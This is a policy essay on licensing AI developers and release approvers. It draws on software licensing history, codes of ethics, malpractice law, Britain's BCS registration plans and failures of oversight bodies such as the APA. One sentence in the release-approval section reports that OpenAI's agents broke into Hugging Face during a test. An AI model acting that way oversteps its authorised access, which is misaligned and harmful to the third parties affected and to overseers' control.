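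Aaron Collins, a member of IEEE-USA's licensing committee, wrote that many competent software engineers had backgrounds that did not prepare them for the general exam. He advised those who could pass it to take the computer engineering exam, which covers the software inside physical devices. Software engineers can therefore still become licensed, though not through an exam devoted to their field.

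British experience suggests the legal reason mattered more. By 1999, software engineers in the UK had been able to become Chartered Engineers for almost a decade. They did not have to take an American-style general exam, and substantial experience could often replace formal training. Yet only a small minority in software development applied, according to Trevor Burridge, a consultant whose account appeared alongside Speed's. Employers didn't ask for the title and it brought no extra pay, so engineers saw no reason to apply.

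Some American engineers seek licences their jobs don't require. Many chemical engineers work for manufacturers exempt from licensing rules, but hundreds still took their licensing exam in 2017. They may have wanted to become consultants later, or to have the credential. Software engineers had less reason to seek a licence, because their customers rarely asked for one and their employers judged them on other skills.

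*Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (Hadley, 2022) concludes from this history that licensing AI developers does not look promising. The security expert Bruce Schneier also used to doubt that licensing software engineers was feasible, and in *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024) he wrote that he was not sure it was feasible now. The history is strong evidence against a voluntary licence, or one that exempts nearly everybody. It is much weaker evidence about a compulsory licence, because no American state required most of its software engineers to get one.

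A legal requirement would have led many more engineers to take the exam, but it would not have answered ACM's technical objection that passing did not show someone could build safe systems. That objection matters less if the purpose of a licence is to help people refuse improper orders, since a board can punish a false test report without knowing how to make software safe. For the researcher with the failed test, a strict rule against false reports would be more useful than an excellent exam.

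### Whether reading a code changes decisions

If licensing developers is too difficult, a code of ethics might still influence them. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Mittelstadt appears to have cited this experiment in arguing against relying on codes.

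Participants imagined they had just joined a company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version, and linked to the full text. Everyone then responded to 11 situations, involving matters such as reporting problems, collecting users' data and being honest with a customer, by picking one of two actions or saying they were unsure.

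The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in any situation, among either students or professionals. The result for students held after the researchers excluded the two students who had barely looked at the material.

One situation in the study by McNamara and colleagues resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed cars to pollute less when they detected an official test. Nineteen students recognised the story, and none of them said they would write the cheating software. Students who did not mention the scandal were more willing to write it. McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known cases may influence developers more than a code of ethics does, though students who follow such news may already be more careful.

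The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. On the question about a responsibility to report, 35 of the 49 professionals with the code (71%) chose the same answer, compared with 33 of the 56 without it (59%). That gap could easily be due to chance, but it could also be real. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured only what the ACM code added to that message. Participants also said what they would do, with no manager pressing them and no job at risk.

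The experiment cannot show what would happen if a board enforced the code. Nobody in the imaginary company could lose a licence for a bad decision, so *p* × *C*, the expected cost of exclusion from the profession, was zero. To test an enforced code, researchers would have to compare people who could lose their licences with similar people who could not.

### Malpractice law without a licence

American courts have refused to treat software developers as professionals. In a leading 1992 case, the judge explained that a profession has, among other things, a qualifying licence, a code of ethics and a system of discipline. People who wanted professional status for computing therefore tried to give it these features. In *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics* (2021), the legal scholar Bryan Choi argues that they had the order backwards. He thinks courts could use malpractice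 law to give a code of ethics some force before anyone creates a licence.

In an ordinary negligence case, a jury asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it can decide that a whole industry's usual practice was careless. In a malpractice case, it asks whether the defendant followed practices that others in the profession accept. Choi would apply the malpractice standard where bad results are unavoidable, experts can reasonably disagree about how to prevent them, and society cannot do without the work. Choi thinks software development meets all three conditions. Under that standard, a code of ethics could help determine who was liable if it reflected what good developers actually did.

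This could give an engineer some leverage, because telling an employer that skipping a test would fall below accepted practice would also warn it of a possible lawsuit. It also partly answers Knight and Leveson's worry about juries, because jurors would have to judge engineers by the profession's standards rather than by their own.

But a malpractice claim normally requires an injury, so an engineer could not normally be sued for a false test report until the model had harmed someone. The employer would also usually pay the damages, so the engineer would have less to lose than one who could lose a licence. The standard also protects poor practice if that is the accepted practice, and with only a handful of frontier AI companies, courts could end up judging them by their own habits.

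In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) was more doubtful about applying the idea to people who build AI models. Choi wrote that AI was not yet an essential service, and that experts might come to agree on how to build deep-learning systems, leaving less need for professional judgement. Choi preferred strict liability for now, under which even a careful developer pays for harm. Courts could later adopt a professional standard for the parts of AI work where experts still disagreed. Sharma, who wants full licensing, objects that a new standard of care is unlikely to change AI development without institutions to govern the profession and a change in its culture.

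### Registration after the Post Office scandal

In Britain, the case for trying again comes largely from the Post Office scandal. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people who ran local post offices were wrongfully prosecuted after faulty accounting software called Horizon wrongly showed money missing, according to BCS (2025), the professional body for computing, formerly the British Computer Society. BCS's chief executive, Sharron Gunn, called for professional standards "with real clout" for leaders as well as developers.

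BCS had already proposed a public register for people in AI and other high-stakes technology roles, who could be struck off for unethical conduct, UKAuthority reported in 2024. It also wanted safe channels for whistleblowers, according to Futurescot. For now, BCS can discipline only its own members. One expert witness for the Post Office resigned his membership after being warned that he might face disciplinary action, according to Engprax (2024), a software audit firm. If registration were compulsory, anyone who resigned from the register would also have to give up the work it covered.

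Engineering Council's *AI professionals should be professionally registered reveals new BCS report* (2025) describes a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 British adults for BCS. In it, 82% agreed that IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should have to register and meet independent standards, but only half thought an independent body such as BCS should be responsible for upholding them. The survey shows the idea is popular, but people often support a safeguard when nobody mentions its cost. BCS would also gain members and influence from compulsory registration.

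BCS recommended that the government make registration a condition of every public sector technology role. People would then have to register to get these jobs, which the Texas scheme didn't require. The government could start with its own staff, without first deciding which private software work to reserve for registered people. But Fujitsu, a private contractor, supplied Horizon, so a rule limited to public employees would have missed many of the people who built and maintained it. To cover contractors' staff, the government would have to put the same condition in its contracts. It could do the same when it buys AI models, though a company that didn't want to register its staff could still sell to everyone else.

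## Choosing which AI work to license, and whom

Lawmakers who wanted to license AI work would have to decide who needs a licence. They could require licences for everyone who builds commercial AI products, only for the people who approve the release of a frontier model, or only for outside evaluators who check a company's models. They could also leave the law as it is and encourage a voluntary title or an oath.

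The best choice depends on what goes wrong at AI companies. If products are dangerous because the people who build them lack skill, many people need training and exams. If skilled people find a danger and their employer overrules them, as in the failed test, it matters more that somebody has the power to stop the release and that the employer can't take it away.

### Licensing everyone who builds AI products

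In the 2025 law review article *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma argues that some engineers don't know how to build better systems and others have employers who tell them not to. As evidence of poor skill, Sharma cites the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out to help hospitals with COVID-19. A review of 731 systems for diagnosing patients or predicting how they would fare found only five that performed adequately in reliable studies.

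Under Sharma's plan, the federal government would create a licensing board of engineers and members of the public. Applicants would have to show they were competent and take courses on safety and ethics. The board and professional associations would set detailed standards, and the profession's tribunals could punish breaches with penalties ranging from extra training or a fine to loss of the licence. Sharma's model for the standards is the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which took thousands of experts six years to prepare. AI standards would have to be much shorter or change much faster to keep up with new models.

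Engineers would also face malpractice claims from people injured by their products. Sharma expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, and therefore to avoid giving orders that might lead to a claim. Under the professional standard that Choi discussed, an engineer with a minority view would be safe if responsible experts shared it. But the standard would also protect an engineer who gave in to a manager on a question where experts disagree, so it would strengthen refusals mainly in clear cases.

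Because large teams build AI products, Sharma would hold whoever gives final approval responsible for all the work, from preparing the data to red-teaming (deliberately trying to make the system misbehave). The idea comes from the Kansas City hotel collapse, after which the engineer who had sealed the structural drawings was held responsible for the whole structural design.

Sharma argues that an AI company couldn't make a licensed engineer break the profession's standards, just as a hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients a day if that would be malpractice. Engineers could "dissent from a top-down order without having to resign", Sharma told Gosier in an October interview (*To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers*, 2026). A professional association would investigate and discipline its members, but also protect them. Sharma added that this was "not a quick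 fix", because a profession also needs engineers who meet, share information and learn from each other.

A licence would let engineers dissent safely only if the law also stopped employers from dismissing them for it. Sheila Horn, the New York Times doctor, had a licence and a duty of confidentiality, but still lost her claim over her dismissal.

It is also unclear who would need Sharma's licence. The board would decide what counts as AI engineering, and Sharma leaves open whether testing a model does. If testing didn't count, the safety researcher would not need a licence, and would have no more to lose by signing the false report than today. Writing in the Law Gazette in late 2023, the barrister Jacob Turner and Tristan Goodman, an AI policy specialist, proposed a wider definition that covers anyone paid to develop AI systems. They would regulate people by what they do rather than by job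 title, as Britain does in financial services. Their definition would probably cover the researcher, but also a programmer who adapts a chatbot to answer questions about a shop's opening hours.

Turner and Goodman's definition would cover paid researchers too, even at a non-profit. Sharma would exempt research labs and open-source communities, just as a doctor who studies new treatments in a laboratory is not practising medicine. This would be hard to apply at a frontier AI company, where the same people may do research and build the product. But without the exemption, the law would have to define when a scientist with an idea and a computer starts doing work that requires a licence. A release is much easier to identify, because it involves a specific company, model and date.

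The lack of an agreed standard of competent practice is a bigger problem for a broad licence than for a narrow one. ACM cited this lack when it objected to licensing software engineers. Sharma (2023), in *Setting a Higher Bar*, replies that professional standards begin as "crude yet important minimum standards" against the worst practices and become more sophisticated over time, which the history of medicine supports. Sharma's argument is a good one for punishing someone who falsifies a test result, since people can recognise falsification without a mature science, but it is much weaker for an exam that decides whether thousands of people may keep their jobs. Without agreed methods to test, such an exam might exclude good engineers and admit bad ones.

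Sharma accepts that some licensing rules mainly keep competitors out. American cosmetologists, for example, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. But Sharma argues that licensing is still justified where customers can't judge the quality of the work and mistakes can hurt other people. Both conditions clearly apply to frontier models but apply less well to the shop's chatbot.

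### Licensing the people who approve a release

Mittelstadt suggested that licensing could begin with developers of high-risk systems or systems for the public sector, such as facial recognition for the police. He thought it odd that governments license people who provide a public service but not the people who build systems to assist or replace them. Developers of frontier models are also obvious candidates. An even narrower law could require licences only for the people who approve a model's release.

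Licensing only the people who approve releases would cost much less than licensing everyone who builds or tests models. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company has 2,500 people who build or test models and 20 who are senior enough to approve a release. A developer's licence takes 200 hours of paid time at $150 an hour, plus $5,000 in fees, or $35,000 in total. An approver's licence costs five times as much because the training is longer and the insurance is more expensive. Licensing the approvers would cost $3.5 million, compared with $87.5 million for the developers.

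| | License everyone | License approvers only |
|---|---|---|
| People who need a licence | 2,500 | 20 |
| Cost per person | $35,000 | $175,000 |
| Total cost | $87.5 million | $3.5 million |

Licensing everyone would cost 25 times as much as the narrow rule. A frontier AI company could probably afford either, but a start-up with 20 developers and no frontier model would pay $700,000 under the broad rule and nothing under the narrow one. Sharma argues that licensing individuals helps small companies, because engineers who leave to start a business keep their licences. That is more plausible if the licence is cheap. The approver's leverage comes from being able to delay a release. The table leaves out the cost of that delay, which could easily be larger than either total.

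Mittelstadt observes that AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, which is a serious objection to giving them a general duty of loyalty. A frontier model may have millions of users, and an early release would benefit some of them but might harm others. Mittelstadt argues that without a common goal, ethical decisions become a competition between interests.

Engineers have a similar difficulty, since the people who drive across a bridge are not the engineer's clients. Licensing law deals with this by giving the engineer a duty to the public and a specific document to seal. The approver of an AI model could likewise owe the public an accurate certificate, without having to decide whether the model was good for humanity.

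Licensing a few approvers could make it easier for a company to escape blame. It might press one of them to sign, then blame that person if the model caused harm. Mittelstadt warned that professional codes direct attention to unethical individuals and away from unethical organisations and business models. Turner and Goodman propose regulating both firms and individuals, so that a regulator could fine or ban either. An approver should answer for a false or careless certificate, and the company should answer for what its model does even if the certificate was accurate.

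Approval at release would also come too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any release that an approver could have blocked. The law could require approval earlier as well, such as before a company lets a new model act on the internet without close supervision. That would cover some of the most dangerous research without requiring every researcher to hold a licence.

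### Licensing outside evaluators

The British government has started with people who mostly work outside the AI companies. It wants to create a profession of AI assurance, which measures and reports whether AI systems are safe and do what they should. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers three ways to improve the quality of this work: certifying or registering the individuals who do it, certifying their methods, or accrediting their firms. The government chose to begin with the individuals because it thought the market was not mature enough for the other two.

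Officials proposed that a consortium first write a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills the work requires. Certification or registration might follow, perhaps starting with auditors, whose work is relatively mature. Officials thought that creating a regulated body immediately "may be premature" because technical standards for AI were still developing and none of the existing certificates in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. They also cited a report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

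Sharma and the British officials agree that standards are immature, but Sharma would start enforcing basic ones while the officials would wait. Waiting makes sense for a rule about which methods an evaluator must use, but less sense for a rule that evaluators must report their findings, which the government could enforce now.

The consortium, led by BCS, began work in June 2026 for an initial year (BCS, *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*). BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* calls a professional register a likely way for members to show that they follow the code. The consortium will also consider how the profession should treat assurance staff inside companies. If the profession admits them, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind in London could one day join the register. In September, BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, told a conference that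 professionals must sometimes challenge something "even if doing so is awkward" (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). Four in five BCS members in a survey wanted recognised ethics training or certification. But a voluntary code can't protect a member whose employer dismisses them for making such a challenge.

Illinois has gone further and made outside audits compulsory. A law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit requirement begins in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*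 (2026) describes detailed rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports.

Auditors in Illinois must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Accountants have such standards, but the British officials found that AI evaluators were still developing theirs. Illinois may speed up that development by making companies buy audits before the standards are agreed. Unlike rules for companies, a licence would come with a board that could stop a dishonest auditor from working for the next client.

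An outside evaluator who refuses to approve a model risks losing a client, which is usually easier to bear than losing a job. Evaluators can also compare several companies. However, the British officials found that companies may withhold information from evaluators to protect trade secrets, or because they don't know how much is safe to share. An annual audit would miss most decisions about individual releases. A licence for outsiders would not help the researcher with the failed test unless the researcher could lawfully send them the original results.

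### A voluntary title or an oath

A professional body could offer a title or an oath without a new law, and nobody would lose a job for declining it. But few software engineers wanted a voluntary credential when their employers didn't ask for one, and AI researchers would probably react the same way. Taking an oath is easier than earning a title because it requires no exam or fee.

*AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* (Suskind, 2025) proposes a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Suskind, a surgeon, offers the wording as a starting point for people who know the field better. One promise is: "I will not create tools that cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed." Taken literally, this could rule out a good deal of work at frontier AI companies, whose methods for controlling their models are imperfect. A researcher and a manager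 could both swear the oath and disagree about whether building a particular model broke it, with nobody to settle the disagreement.

OCTAI, a University of Oxford group on theology and AI, planned an invitation-only workshop to write the first version of an "Oxford Oath", and has published a draft with versions for religious and non-religious people. *Oxford Oath and open letter text* includes a promise to "demonstrate honesty in how I describe my work", which would rule out signing the false test report. The accompanying letter acknowledges that people vary widely in their power to change things or speak out. That is realistic, but it also means that keeping such an oath is hardest for people with the least protection.

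*Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?*, a 2021 article by Siafakas, a professor of medicine, makes a more ambitious proposal. He hopes an oath would protect scientists from malicious employers. His version commits them to preventing corrupt practices "even if my life is in danger". He suggests people who broke it could lose the right to work in AI, but only a licensing law could impose that penalty. He also admits that the Hippocratic Oath did not prevent the crimes of Nazi doctors or the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated.

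An oath may still make it easier to refuse. A researcher could remind a manager of a promise that both had made in front of their colleagues, and the manager might be embarrassed to insist. But a manager who cares more about the release date can insist anyway. Oaths would probably work best as an introduction to enforceable rules.

### A worked design for release approval

If lawmakers want to help staff who find a danger, they should probably start by licensing the people who approve model releases. The group is small, a company can't release a model without an approver, and the standard approvers must meet can be simple. Outside evaluators could settle disputes. The following design borrows from the rules on reservoirs.

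The law would prohibit a company from releasing a frontier model until a licensed approver had signed a certificate. The company would have to give the regulator the approver's name before testing began, so that it couldn't look for someone more willing after seeing the results. The approver could be an employee, and would certify that:

- the company ran every minimum test on the version it plans to release;
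- the test report includes all the results, including failures and repeated attempts;
- the model met each pass mark, which the company and the regulator agreed before testing;
- the approver saw the original records and could question the people who ran the tests.

The certificate would not promise that the model was safe, because requiring that promise would either stop every release or get approvers used to signing statements they didn't believe. The law should also forbid the company from advertising the certificate as proof of safety.

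The minimum tests could begin with the dangers California's SB 53 already treats as catastrophic, such as a model giving expert help with biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks itself. The regulator would update the tests at least twice a year. They would be crude at first, as Sharma expects early standards to be. A model could pass them all and still be dangerous in a way nobody had tested.

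An approver would have to refuse if the model failed a minimum test, if records were missing or false, or if the company had changed the model since the tests. They could also refuse if they believed a test had measured the wrong thing, but they would have to give technical reasons in writing. Disliking the company's customers or thinking the whole industry was moving too fast would not be grounds for refusal. A power to block any release for any reason would amount to control of the company, and legislatures are unlikely to give an employee that much power.

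Sharma would give the profession more power than this. AI engineers could collectively prohibit releasing the most capable models for anyone to download if they concluded that such releases were against the public interest, and Meta could not make its staff carry them out. Such a ban would bind companies and users who had no vote on it. Elected lawmakers, with advice from engineers, seem better placed to decide.

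If the approver refused to sign the certificate, the company could appeal to a referee, an outside evaluator with no financial ties to the company. The referee would normally have ten working days to decide, and the company couldn't release the model in the meantime. A referee who thought the approver was wrong would sign the certificate in their own name and take responsibility for it, so the approver would never have to sign something they believed to be false. The company would pay for the appeal, whatever the result.

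The law would also limit what the company could do to get a signature. The company couldn't hide a refusal from the referee, replace the approver without telling the regulator why, or link the approver's bonus to the release date. It couldn't dismiss, demote or threaten the approver for refusing, or a tester for sending the approver a result. Each of these would be an offence, with a fine based on the company's revenue. A large AI company might treat the Illinois law's highest penalty, $3 million for a repeated violation, as a cost of doing business.

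These rules would apply to any frontier model offered to customers in the country, wherever the company built it. That partly answers the worry that licensing would slow only domestic companies, although the rules would be hard to enforce against a foreign model that anyone can download. In the October interview, Sharma said that American companies would not slow down unless their foreign competitors did too, and that this would take a multilateral agreement.

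Under this design, the safety researcher who runs the failed test doesn't need a licence. The manager can still demand a false report, but the approver must see the original records, so the real result should reach the approver even if the researcher signs the false report. If the manager alters the records first, the researcher can tell the approver directly and is legally protected. The approver then has to refuse the release, and risks losing their licence if they approve it anyway. The company can release the model only after fixing it and running the test again.

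Suppose instead that the model narrowly fails the cyberattack test, and the manager argues in good faith that the test environment had a fault. The approver must still refuse, because the recorded result is a failure. The company can appeal, and the referee checks the environment and perhaps repeats the test. If the fault was real and the model passes, the referee signs and the company has lost about two weeks. If the model fails again, the manager has to delay the release, and neither the researcher nor the approver has had to resign to force the delay.

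## Setting up a professional body that employers do not control

Licensing release approvers would require a licensing board. If AI companies controlled that board, they could use it to remove an approver who refused to sign, leaving the approver worse off than without a licence. The law creating the board would have to settle who appoints its members, who pays for it, who may complain to it, what proof it needs and what penalties it can impose, each of which other professions have got wrong.

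### Who appoints the board

In 2005, ten years before it barred psychologists from national security interrogations, the American Psychological Association (APA) adopted guidance that let them take part. The APA later hired lawyers to find out how this had happened. Their report, *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015), concluded that APA officials had "colluded" with Defense Department officials to produce guidance that restrained the department no more than its own rules did.

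The committee that chose the task force to write the guidance had a list of 111 nominees, about 70% of whom did not work for the military or the government. It also had a letter from Debra Dunivin, the army's lead psychologist supporting interrogations at Guantánamo, naming the people Dunivin wanted. The committee chose ten members, six of them from the military or the Defense Department. The chair, who came from outside the department, had no vote, so those six were a majority of the nine voting members. A random draw from the nominees would have produced six or more government psychologists about one time in twenty.

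Dunivin's husband, Russ Newman, was one of APA's most powerful executives. He took part in the task force's meeting, and nobody disclosed the conflict of interest. Stephen Behnke, APA's ethics director, drafted the report over two and a half days. Its main test, that interrogations should be "safe, legal, ethical, and effective", came from a draft military policy that Dunivin and another army psychologist, Morgan Banks, had written. Michael Wessells, one of the three outsiders with a vote, wanted to use the Geneva Conventions to define abuse, but the majority refused. The final guidance prohibited torture and degrading treatment without defining them, although APA officials knew that the government defined torture very narrowly. APA's directors then declared an emergency and adopted the report by email within a week. Normally, only APA's larger Council of Representatives could make such a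 report official policy.

According to Hoffman and colleagues, APA's main motive was to please the department, which was one of the largest employers of psychologists and gave psychologists millions of dollars in grants and contracts. They found no evidence that APA officials knew about the government's harsh interrogation programme, but concluded that the officials had strong reasons to suspect abuse and avoided finding out. Military psychologists have disputed this account. The Society for Military Psychology's *Hoffman Independent Review* describes a task force report that questions the review's accuracy and completeness, and five people the review criticised, including Behnke and Banks, sued for defamation. But the membership of APA's ethics task force is documented, and it would have been a poor choice even if everyone had acted in good faith.

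An AI licensing board could end up in a similar position without any secret emails. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for a few companies or own shares in them. If licence holders elected the board, they would mostly be electing colleagues. A board member with $2 million of shares in an AI company would lose $100,000 by voting for a strict ruling that reduced the shares' value by 5%. A member who worked for a competitor would have the opposite bias, because a delay to one company's model helps its rivals. Members with a conflict of interest usually step aside, but this doesn't work if nearly everyone has one.

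Congress faced much the same problem with auditors after the Enron scandal. In 2002 it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has five members, only two of whom may be current or former certified public accountants. An AI board could have seven members, three of them with technical experience. No member should work for an AI company or own shares in one. Shares in private companies can be hard to sell, so the law might have to make the company buy back a member's shares at a recent price. Working researchers could still advise the board in writing, without a vote.

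If the profession doesn't appoint the board, the government probably will, which is also risky. In July 2025 the chairman of the SEC asked Erica Williams to resign as chair of the auditors' board, which the SEC appoints. A government that wants AI models for its army may also want a lenient board, much as the Pentagon wanted lenient ethics guidance. Fixed terms would help, as would dividing the appointments among the government, the legislature and an independent scientific body.

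### Who pays

Before 2002, the Public Oversight Board supervised American auditors, and the accountants' professional institute funded it. In 2000 the SEC asked the board to check whether the large firms were obeying the rules on independence from their clients. The part of the institute that financed the board refused to pay for the checks. The board voted to dissolve itself in January 2002. Its successor gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies, which the accountants can't withhold.

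Fees from licence holders fund most licensing boards. That works for a state with tens of thousands of nurses, but it would not work for a narrow AI licence. If six companies had 20 approvers each and the board needed $2 million a year, each approver would owe almost $17,000. Employers would end up paying, and a company that cut its number of approvers would also cut the board's income. It would be safer to fund the board through a levy on the companies, with the rate fixed by law and the money collected by the tax authority, because the companies couldn't then threaten to stop paying.

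### Who may complain

Sharma has in mind complaints from colleagues and members of the public. Employers would also need to be able to complain, since a company is often the first to learn that someone has falsified a record. But an employer can use a complaint to punish someone for raising a concern.

The GMC, Britain's medical regulator, has faced this problem. *GMC to commission independent review into treatment of whistleblowers* (Rimmer, 2014) reported that the GMC's confidential helpline had received over 1,000 calls in about two years and led to 71 investigations of doctors' fitness to practise. The GMC's chief executive told members of Parliament that it had things to learn from its dealings with whistleblowers. It then asked Sir Anthony Hooper, a retired appeal judge, to examine how it treated them, including those who were under investigation.

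Hooper (2015) recommended that the GMC ask any organisation referring a doctor whether that doctor had raised concerns about patient safety. If so, the GMC should look into the background before deciding whether to open a full investigation. He also wanted the person making the referral to declare that its contents were true, and GMC staff to be trained in whistleblowing cases. He also proposed an online system, run by an independent organisation, where health professionals could record that they had raised a concern. A dated entry would make it harder for an employer to claim later that it had not known about the concern.

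The GMC published an action plan, *Our work to address the recommendations in Sir Anthony Hooper's review*. In 2016 it began a pilot in which employers referring a doctor had to disclose whether the doctor had raised safety concerns, and to declare that the referral was accurate and fair. It also began making preliminary enquiries in such cases. These changes are sensible, but an employer can lie, and it is hard to tell how many retaliatory referrals the new questions have prevented. A 2019 report for the GMC also found that employers referred ethnic minority doctors at more than twice the rate of white doctors, and the GMC later set a target of ending the difference by 2026.

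An AI board could copy Hooper's questions and add a deadline. If a company complained about an approver while a release awaited that approver's signature, the board could treat the complaint as possible retaliation until it had seen the test records. It should also accept anonymous reports, though it couldn't punish anyone based on an anonymous report alone.

The board's own staff might have concerns too. In December 2015 the Professional Standards Authority's *A report on the investigation into the General Dental Council's handling* examined how Britain's dental regulator had treated a whistleblower's disclosure about its Investigating Committee, which screened complaints against dentists. MDDUS's *Whistleblowing incident prompts major GDC overhaul* describes the changes that followed, including a review of the council's whistleblowing policy. The council's chair said it had "eradicated"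 the practices the report criticised. The case came to light partly because the Authority oversees Britain's health regulators. An AI board would need similar oversight, such as an outside auditor who reads a sample of the complaints the board closes.

### What proof the board needs

APA's rules gave its ethics office reason to act on a complaint if the alleged conduct, once proved, would be a breach. But in 2007, when someone complained that psychologists under Colonel Larry James had taken part in abusive interrogations at Guantánamo, the investigator recommended closing the case because the complainant had supplied no evidence that James ever used isolation or sensory deprivation. The complainant would have needed to supply evidence that an investigation was supposed to find. Hoffman and colleagues criticised the investigator for demanding more proof than the rules required.

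They also found that the office's staff usually investigated complaints by reading whatever the two sides sent in. The rules allowed staff to approach other witnesses, but staff did not do so. The office kept a case against another army psychologist, John Leso, open for six years without getting past a "preliminary investigation", then closed it, saying that nobody could prove the allegations. By contrast, Hoffman's six lawyers spent nearly eight months on their investigation, reviewed more than 50,000 documents and interviewed 148 people. The Society for Military Psychology put the cost at almost $5 million, so no board could investigate every complaint this thoroughly.

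Weak investigations reduce *p*, the chance that the board catches and punishes a false signature, which had to exceed 5% in the earlier example. Suppose that two-thirds of false signatures lead to a report, that the board properly investigates half of those reports, and that it proves half of the cases it investigates. Then

*p* = 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 ≈ 17%,

which is comfortably enough. If the board properly investigated only one report in ten, *p* would fall to about 3%, and an approver who cared only about money and career would sign.

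An AI board would therefore need a low threshold for opening a case and a higher one for punishing someone. It could investigate any allegation that would be a breach if true, unless the records plainly contradicted it. It would find against the approver only if a breach was more likely than not. The GMC has used that standard since 2008, although some American boards require stronger evidence. The AI board would also need legal power to demand test logs and copies of the model from the company. Otherwise the company could choose which records to hand over, and so protect an approver who did what it wanted or ruin one who didn't.

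### What penalties the board can impose

APA's members could avoid its penalties by leaving. In 2005 someone complained about James Mitchell, a psychologist who had worked on the CIA's interrogations. The ethics office found three members with that name but did not check whether he was one of them. He was, and he resigned nine months later while the complaint was still pending. An AI board should be able to finish a case and publish its decision after someone gives up their licence.

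The board also needs penalties short of losing the licence, such as a warning, compulsory training or a period of supervised work, because a board whose only penalty ends a career will often impose none. Medical regulators can temporarily suspend a doctor before a hearing if patients may be in danger. But if an AI company could get an approver suspended just by making an allegation, it could remove the person blocking a release within days. The board should therefore hear from the approver before suspending them, and the release should wait for a replacement chosen by the regulator, not the company.

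Publishing its reasons for closing cases would have made it harder for APA to treat psychologists leniently. Behnke told the public that APA would deal with any misconduct "very directly and very clearly". In private, staff justified closing cases partly by arguing that the ethical standards were too vague. If APA had published that reasoning, its members could have demanded clearer standards.

### When a profession acts like a cartel

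A board that employers don't control may still serve the profession at the public's expense. American competition law is the main protection against this, and it limits what AI researchers could do together.

In 1964 NSPE, the American engineers' society, added a rule to its code of ethics against members bidding against each other on price. A client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The government sued in 1972, and the society argued that price competition would push engineers into cheap, inefficient or unsafe designs (NSPE, *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law*, 2025).

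The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), without deciding whether the danger was real. Under the Sherman Act, the main federal competition statute, a court asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. The society argued that competition itself was harmful, which the court called "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". If engineers needed an exception for public safety, Congress would have to create it. The court accepted that some ethical rules regulate and promote competition, and said the society could ask permission to adopt a narrower rule against deceptively low bids.

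An AI profession could therefore probably prohibit false test reports, because honest reports help customers compare products. A rule against members helping to train models above a certain size would be much riskier. Its supporters would have to argue that the public is safer when companies compete less, and the engineers lost with that argument.

Boards that a state creates have some protection, because competition law generally doesn't apply to a state's own policies. The U.S. Supreme Court limited that protection in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). Six of the dental board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. Dentists had complained about cheaper teeth-whitening businesses, mostly about their prices and rarely about harm to customers. The board then sent at least 47 letters ordering the businesses and their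 suppliers to stop. In many of the letters, it warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime, although state law did not mention teeth whitening. The businesses stopped offering the service in North Carolina.

The court held that a board controlled by people who work in the occupation it regulates is immune only when the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must examine the substance of a decision that restricts competition, must be able to veto or change it, and can't compete in the same market. It isn't enough that the state could have stepped in. NSPE said it was disappointed by the decision and warned of a "chilling effect" on engineering boards.

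That fear seems exaggerated for ordinary discipline, since punishing an engineer for a false certificate doesn't normally restrict competition. The ruling matters more when a board decides what counts as its profession's work. An AI board run by evaluators might declare that only they could test a chatbot for a bank, and send warning letters to anyone else who did. A board with a minority of practitioners would be less likely to do this, and would probably not need the same supervision. If Congress created a federal board, as Sharma proposes, it could also write any exemption into the law.

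### Why a union may refuse together

A strike is an agreement to stop working among people who could otherwise compete for jobs. In 1908 the US Supreme Court treated a hatters' union boycott as an illegal restraint of trade. Congress responded with a 1914 law under which human labour is not "a commodity or article of commerce", and a 1932 law that stopped federal courts from banning most peaceful strikes. In 1941 the court read the two laws together and held that a union is exempt from the Sherman Act if it acts in its own interest and does not combine with groups outside the labour movement. The exemption exists because an employee usually has too little power to bargain with a company alone.

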